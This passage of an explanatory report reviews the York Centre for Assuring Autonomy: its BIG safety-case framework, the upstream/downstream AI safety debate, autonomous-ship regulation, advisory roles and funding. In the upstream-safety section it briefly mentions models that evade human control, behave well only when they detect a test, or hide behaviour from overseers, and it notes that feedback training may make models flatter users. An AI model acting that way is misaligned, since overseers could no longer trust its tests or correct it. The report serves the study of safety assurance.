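The Foundation's funding is clearest for AMLAS. The 2021 guidance credits only the Foundation and the university, through the AAIP, and the wildfire paper credits only the AAIP. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance* describes the programme behind SACE as Foundation-funded. PRAISE shares two authors with SACE, Habli and McDermid, and McDermid directed the AAIP, so the Foundation probably funded PRAISE too, perhaps alongside other grants. The latest version of SACE, which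 mainly changes the verification stage, was issued by York under the Centre's name in July 2026, so the second grant has probably helped pay for its upkeep.

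## What the Centre has done since 2024

In March 2025 the Centre combined its three methods into a single structure and added a part for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. It calls the result the BIG argument, short for "Balanced, Integrated and Grounded". Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) wrote *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* to show how a whole safety argument for AI fits together, from who benefits from a system to how a single model inside it was tested.

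### The structure of the BIG argument

The developer puts an ethics argument at the top and supports it with one or more arguments about systems. An AI navigation service for aircraft, for example, might need separate arguments for its ground and airborne equipment. The developer supports each system argument with arguments about the AI models inside that system.

| Part | Main claim | Origin |
|---|---|---|
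| Ethics | Benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed | PRAISE |
| System | The whole system is sufficiently safe throughout its life | SACE |
| Purpose-specific model | A model trained for one job meets the safety requirements assigned to it | AMLAS |
| General-purpose model | The model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes | New to York, adapted from other researchers |

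SACE and AMLAS already fitted together, so the main changes are the ethics argument above them and the new option for general-purpose models below. Habli and colleagues also extended SACE's system claim to cover a system's "entire operational life". They write that a safety case should change as new evidence comes in, but their paper focuses on the argument's structure rather than on how to update it.

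The clearest example of the parts working together is a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors give these patients vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and a sudden change of dose can cause dangerously low pressure or an irregular heartbeat. York researchers examined a model trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The model recommended a large change between consecutive doses in 35 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for the clinicians who treated the same patients.

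The researchers then added a penalty to the formula that the model minimises during training:

λ × max(|V| − 0.75, 0)

V is the change in dose, in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. The penalty is zero for changes up to 0.75 and grows above that, and λ sets its weight. The researchers also gave the model information about relative changes in dose. After retraining, it recommended large changes in 8 per cent of cases, a big improvement but still nearly three times the clinicians' rate. The figures do not show whether patients would have done better. The example shows how a developer can trace a clinical danger to one term in a training formula.

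A system's design can also reduce what the developer has to prove about a model. If an AI component steadies a drone, a separate monitor could block extreme commands before they reach the propellers. Habli and colleagues point out that such monitors are harder to build for some AI components. For instance, a monitor checking an image classifier in flight usually has no correct answer to compare with the classifier's output.

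For a general-purpose model, the developer considers each dangerous capability and argues either that it cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk enough. Those controls might include training the model to behave in a trustworthy way or having a credible AI adviser oversee it. Habli and colleagues took this reasoning from a 2024 proposal by Joshua Clymer and three other AI safety researchers. They redrew it in York's notation and required developers to define terms such as "unacceptable outcomes". They also warned that such arguments were at an early stage and had not yet received independent scrutiny.

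The Centre for Assuring Autonomy (2025) called BIG a "sustainable, scalable and practical solution" in its launch announcement. Habli, quoted in the same announcement, called it "an actionable position paper" and a first step, which seems a fairer description. The paper does not apply all four parts to any single system. Most of its examples, including the wildfire satellites and the infusion pumps, come from work published before the Centre opened, and Habli and colleagues call for case studies of real AI systems.

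### Upstream and downstream safety

By including general-purpose models, York entered a dispute about what a safety case for such a model should cover. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) named the two approaches in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. Downstream work assesses a system in the setting where people will use it. For a driverless car, engineers would consider the roads, speed limits and weather it will meet. Upstream work examines a model apart from any particular use, for example to find out whether it could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

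York's view is that safety depends on context, so a model cannot be safe or unsafe by itself. Habli and colleagues give the example of a model that explains how to make a biological weapon, which leads to harm only if somebody wants to use the information and has the resources to do so. They write that the model "does not, on its own, have the capability of producing harm". This view is reasonable for a model that only answers questions, but less so for one that can act by itself, for instance by running commands on a computer network.

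Habli developed the criticism further with two York colleagues in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), which reviewed the safety cases that AI companies, the UK AI Security Institute and independent researchers had sketched for the most capable models. Those researchers had cited the record of safety cases in industries such as nuclear power to justify using them for AI. Feakins and colleagues reply that this justification fails if the researchers drop those industries' methods.

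Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is about the timing of safety cases for AI models, which they want to start with development and continue until the developer retires the model. The cases mostly start with a finished model, and the argument for releasing it is that tests have not found dangerous behaviour. Engineers can call an aircraft engine safe because they made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests are only part of their evidence.

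Feakins and colleagues also found faults in individual arguments. One safety case claimed that a model posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack and cited evidence, but did not explain how the evidence supported the claim. Clymer and his co-authors had limited their analysis to catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. Feakins and colleagues asked whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage is that large.

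As an alternative, they propose the ordinary steps of risk management: remove a hazard if possible, reduce it if not, and record who accepts what remains. They apply these steps to the risk that a model helps someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The developer cannot remove all the relevant information from the training data, because there is too much data to check. It therefore trains the model on human feedback to discourage harmful answers, then trains it further because the feedback is imperfect. Someone at the company must formally accept the remaining risks, including the risk that training on human feedback has made the model more inclined to flatter its users.

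This example is useful as a plan, but it doesn't show that the plan would work. Feakins and colleagues support their full argument with published research rather than evidence about one real model, and they don't estimate how much each step would reduce the weapons risk.

They also have trouble with the most extreme risks. They note that even a tiny chance of existential catastrophe would seem to make the severity in a risk assessment infinite. Their answer is the British principle that a company should reduce risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. But if the possible harm really is infinite, no cost is too high, and the company could never justify releasing the model.

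The upstream side's best answer is that some large-scale risks arise before anybody releases a model, or across all its uses at once. Developers test and study new models on their own computers, where a model that could break into networks might do damage. A model that behaved well only when it detected a test would undermine every safety case that relied on that test, whether in hospitals or cars.

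Habli and colleagues accept much of this. They compare such capabilities to what engineers call a common cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards together. They write that developers should ensure with high confidence, whatever the context, that models do not hide their behaviour during tests or undermine oversight. They would assess the safety risk itself once the developer knew where the model would be used, which could be too late to prevent an accident in the laboratory. York's own principles could be applied earlier, because a laboratory is also a context, with its own network, staff and hazards. A developer could write a safety case for testing a model before the tests began.

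Another objection is that the older methods do not suit AI. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note that engineers design an aircraft to a specification, whereas AI developers discover what a model can do after training it. Assessors often have no agreed correct answers to test against, so they compare the model with whatever it would replace. A supplier may also update a model without telling the companies that have built products on it.

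York has some experience of judging safety by comparison with an existing system, since the wildfire team took its limit on false alarms from NASA's service. Unannounced updates are a bigger problem for BIG, because a hospital's safety case could depend on a model that had changed since the hospital tested it. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) extends BIG to organisations that build closed-source models into products such as clinical assistants. The supplier and the hospital would probably each have to write part of a complete argument, and the supplier might have to share evidence that it would prefer to keep private.

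### Autonomous ships

Since 2024, the rules have changed most clearly in shipping, one of the Centre's three priority areas alongside cars and health and social care. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for remotely operated and autonomous cargo ships. The code took effect on 1 July and covers large cargo ships that trade internationally. It is voluntary for at least two years, according to the IMO.

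The mandatory version of the code is due to enter into force on 1 January 2032, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*. First, IMO's safety committee is due to set up a working group in December 2026 to plan how countries will gain experience with the code. Work on the mandatory version is to follow in 2028, with adoption by July 2030.

The Foundation commissioned the Centre to review the code while it was still a draft. The review was advisory, and its effect on the final text is hard to identify. According to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Global cooperation brings breakthrough on first international Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026), over 100 partners, including academics, took part in the negotiations, and the agency's team worked on the code for eight years. The agency does not mention York. The Centre may have more influence on the mandatory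 code, since regulators will need evidence from real ships and a way to judge it.

The Centre's 2025 project with DNV could lead to more direct use of the Centre's methods. DNV writes standards that shipowners follow, including the one for remote operators that the Swansea lawyers welcomed. It could therefore adopt a York method without waiting for an international agreement.

York has also tried to measure the industry's confidence. At the Centre's maritime launch in London, guests named safety assurance, the business case and regulation as the main barriers to autonomy, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Confidence in autonomous systems key to wide-scale adoption in the maritime industry*. The Centre's *Navigating Towards Autonomy* (2024) describes a survey at a later workshop. Within six months, the typical answer about the development of safety assurance had moved from "not at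 all confident" to "somewhat confident". Respondents had chosen to attend a York workshop, so the change may be weak evidence about shipping as a whole.

The Centre's more recent work concerns maritime pilots, who guide ships in and out of port. Kate Preston, a human factors researcher at the Centre, argued on its blog in February 2026 that developers must understand the complexity of piloting before they introduce autonomy. In August, according to the Centre, she and her colleague John Molloy attended the International Maritime Pilots' Association congress in Bali. This is a welcome change of emphasis, because Preston's review of the AAIP demonstrators had criticised most of them for neglecting the wider workplace.

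### Nuclear sites, hospitals and air traffic control

The Centre's work in other industries has mostly consisted of research, demonstrations and advice. In January 2025 it showed regulators and companies how it had approached the safety of a robotic arm for dismantling nuclear facilities, according to its *2025 news* (2025). A showcase lets regulators question the engineers, but approval to use the arm on a nuclear site would require much more.

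In the same month, the Centre announced its support for CERSI-AI, a new centre of excellence in regulating healthcare AI and digital health technologies. CERSI-AI is meant to help regulators balance innovation with safety. York can contribute methods and expertise through it, but regulators will still decide which products to allow and what evidence to require.

The air traffic project began as the AAIP was giving way to the Centre. According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's news archive, the AAIP and the research team at NATS, which runs Britain's air traffic control, announced in January 2024 that they would study how to assure automated decision-making tools. The project is a demanding test for York's methods because the tools have to work alongside controllers in an already complicated system. After outages in the NATS system caused widespread disruption in 2026, McDermid commented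 publicly in September on what had gone wrong and how to make the system more resilient.

### McDermid as a government adviser

McDermid's most prominent advisory role has been on the international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, which informs governments about its benefits and risks. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *A Year of Impact* describes him as a senior adviser on the report and credits him with helping to shape the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. He was also a senior adviser for the 2025 summit in France.

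McDermid advised on the report, but his personal influence is difficult to judge because the 2025 edition lists more than 90 authors. York's views on safety cases do not seem to have prevailed. Feakins and colleagues, who include McDermid's research director, later criticised the report's treatment of the subject. They point out that it defined safety cases using the work of Clymer and other upstream researchers. It also cited a suggestion by Clymer's team that assessors review "risk cases" alongside safety cases, an approach they say the Ministry of Defence had already rejected.

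McDermid also advises Britain's Department for Transport. He joined its College of Experts in 2024, and in June 2026 the department appointed him to its Science Advisory Council, according to the Institute for Safe Autonomy's *2026 news* (2026). The appointment gives him a regular way to put York's ideas to officials.

### Money from other funders

Besides the Foundation's second grant, the Centre has attracted public money from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. In April 2025 it announced a £460,000 ARIA grant for SAFER-ADS, a project on how to use the most advanced AI models safely in driverless cars. According to the Centre's *Safe autonomous driving moves a step closer thanks to new ARIA funding* (2025), the team will simulate real driving situations and write a safety case compatible with existing automotive standards.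 The team wants to find out what happens when engineers extend safety methods from narrow components, such as one that classifies objects, to AI with a much broader role in driving.

The money comes from ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which aims to show that developers can give quantitative guarantees of safety. Feakins and colleagues doubt that formal mathematical methods will cope with the complexity of general-purpose neural networks. SAFER-ADS could provide useful evidence on this question, although success in simulation would not show how a car behaves on a real road. ARIA also funds an earlier York project, ULTIMATE, which develops ways to model uncertainty, but York's announcement does not give the amount of that funding.

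The £460,000 is less than a tenth of the roughly £6 million that York and other funders may have to find for the Centre.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's main research funder, pays for SAINTS, a centre at York that trains doctoral students in safe AI. York was one of 16 universities to receive money for such centres, and announced its award in November 2023, shortly before the Centre opened. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of Safe AI experts* describes it as an award to the AAIP, so the Foundation's first grant may have helped York win it.

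SAINTS has since supported some of the Centre's best-known work. Habli and colleagues acknowledge both SAINTS and the Foundation's partnership with York in the BIG paper. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge only SAINTS in their 2026 critique, so the Foundation does not appear to have paid for that work directly, though it funds the Centre, where Habli is research director.
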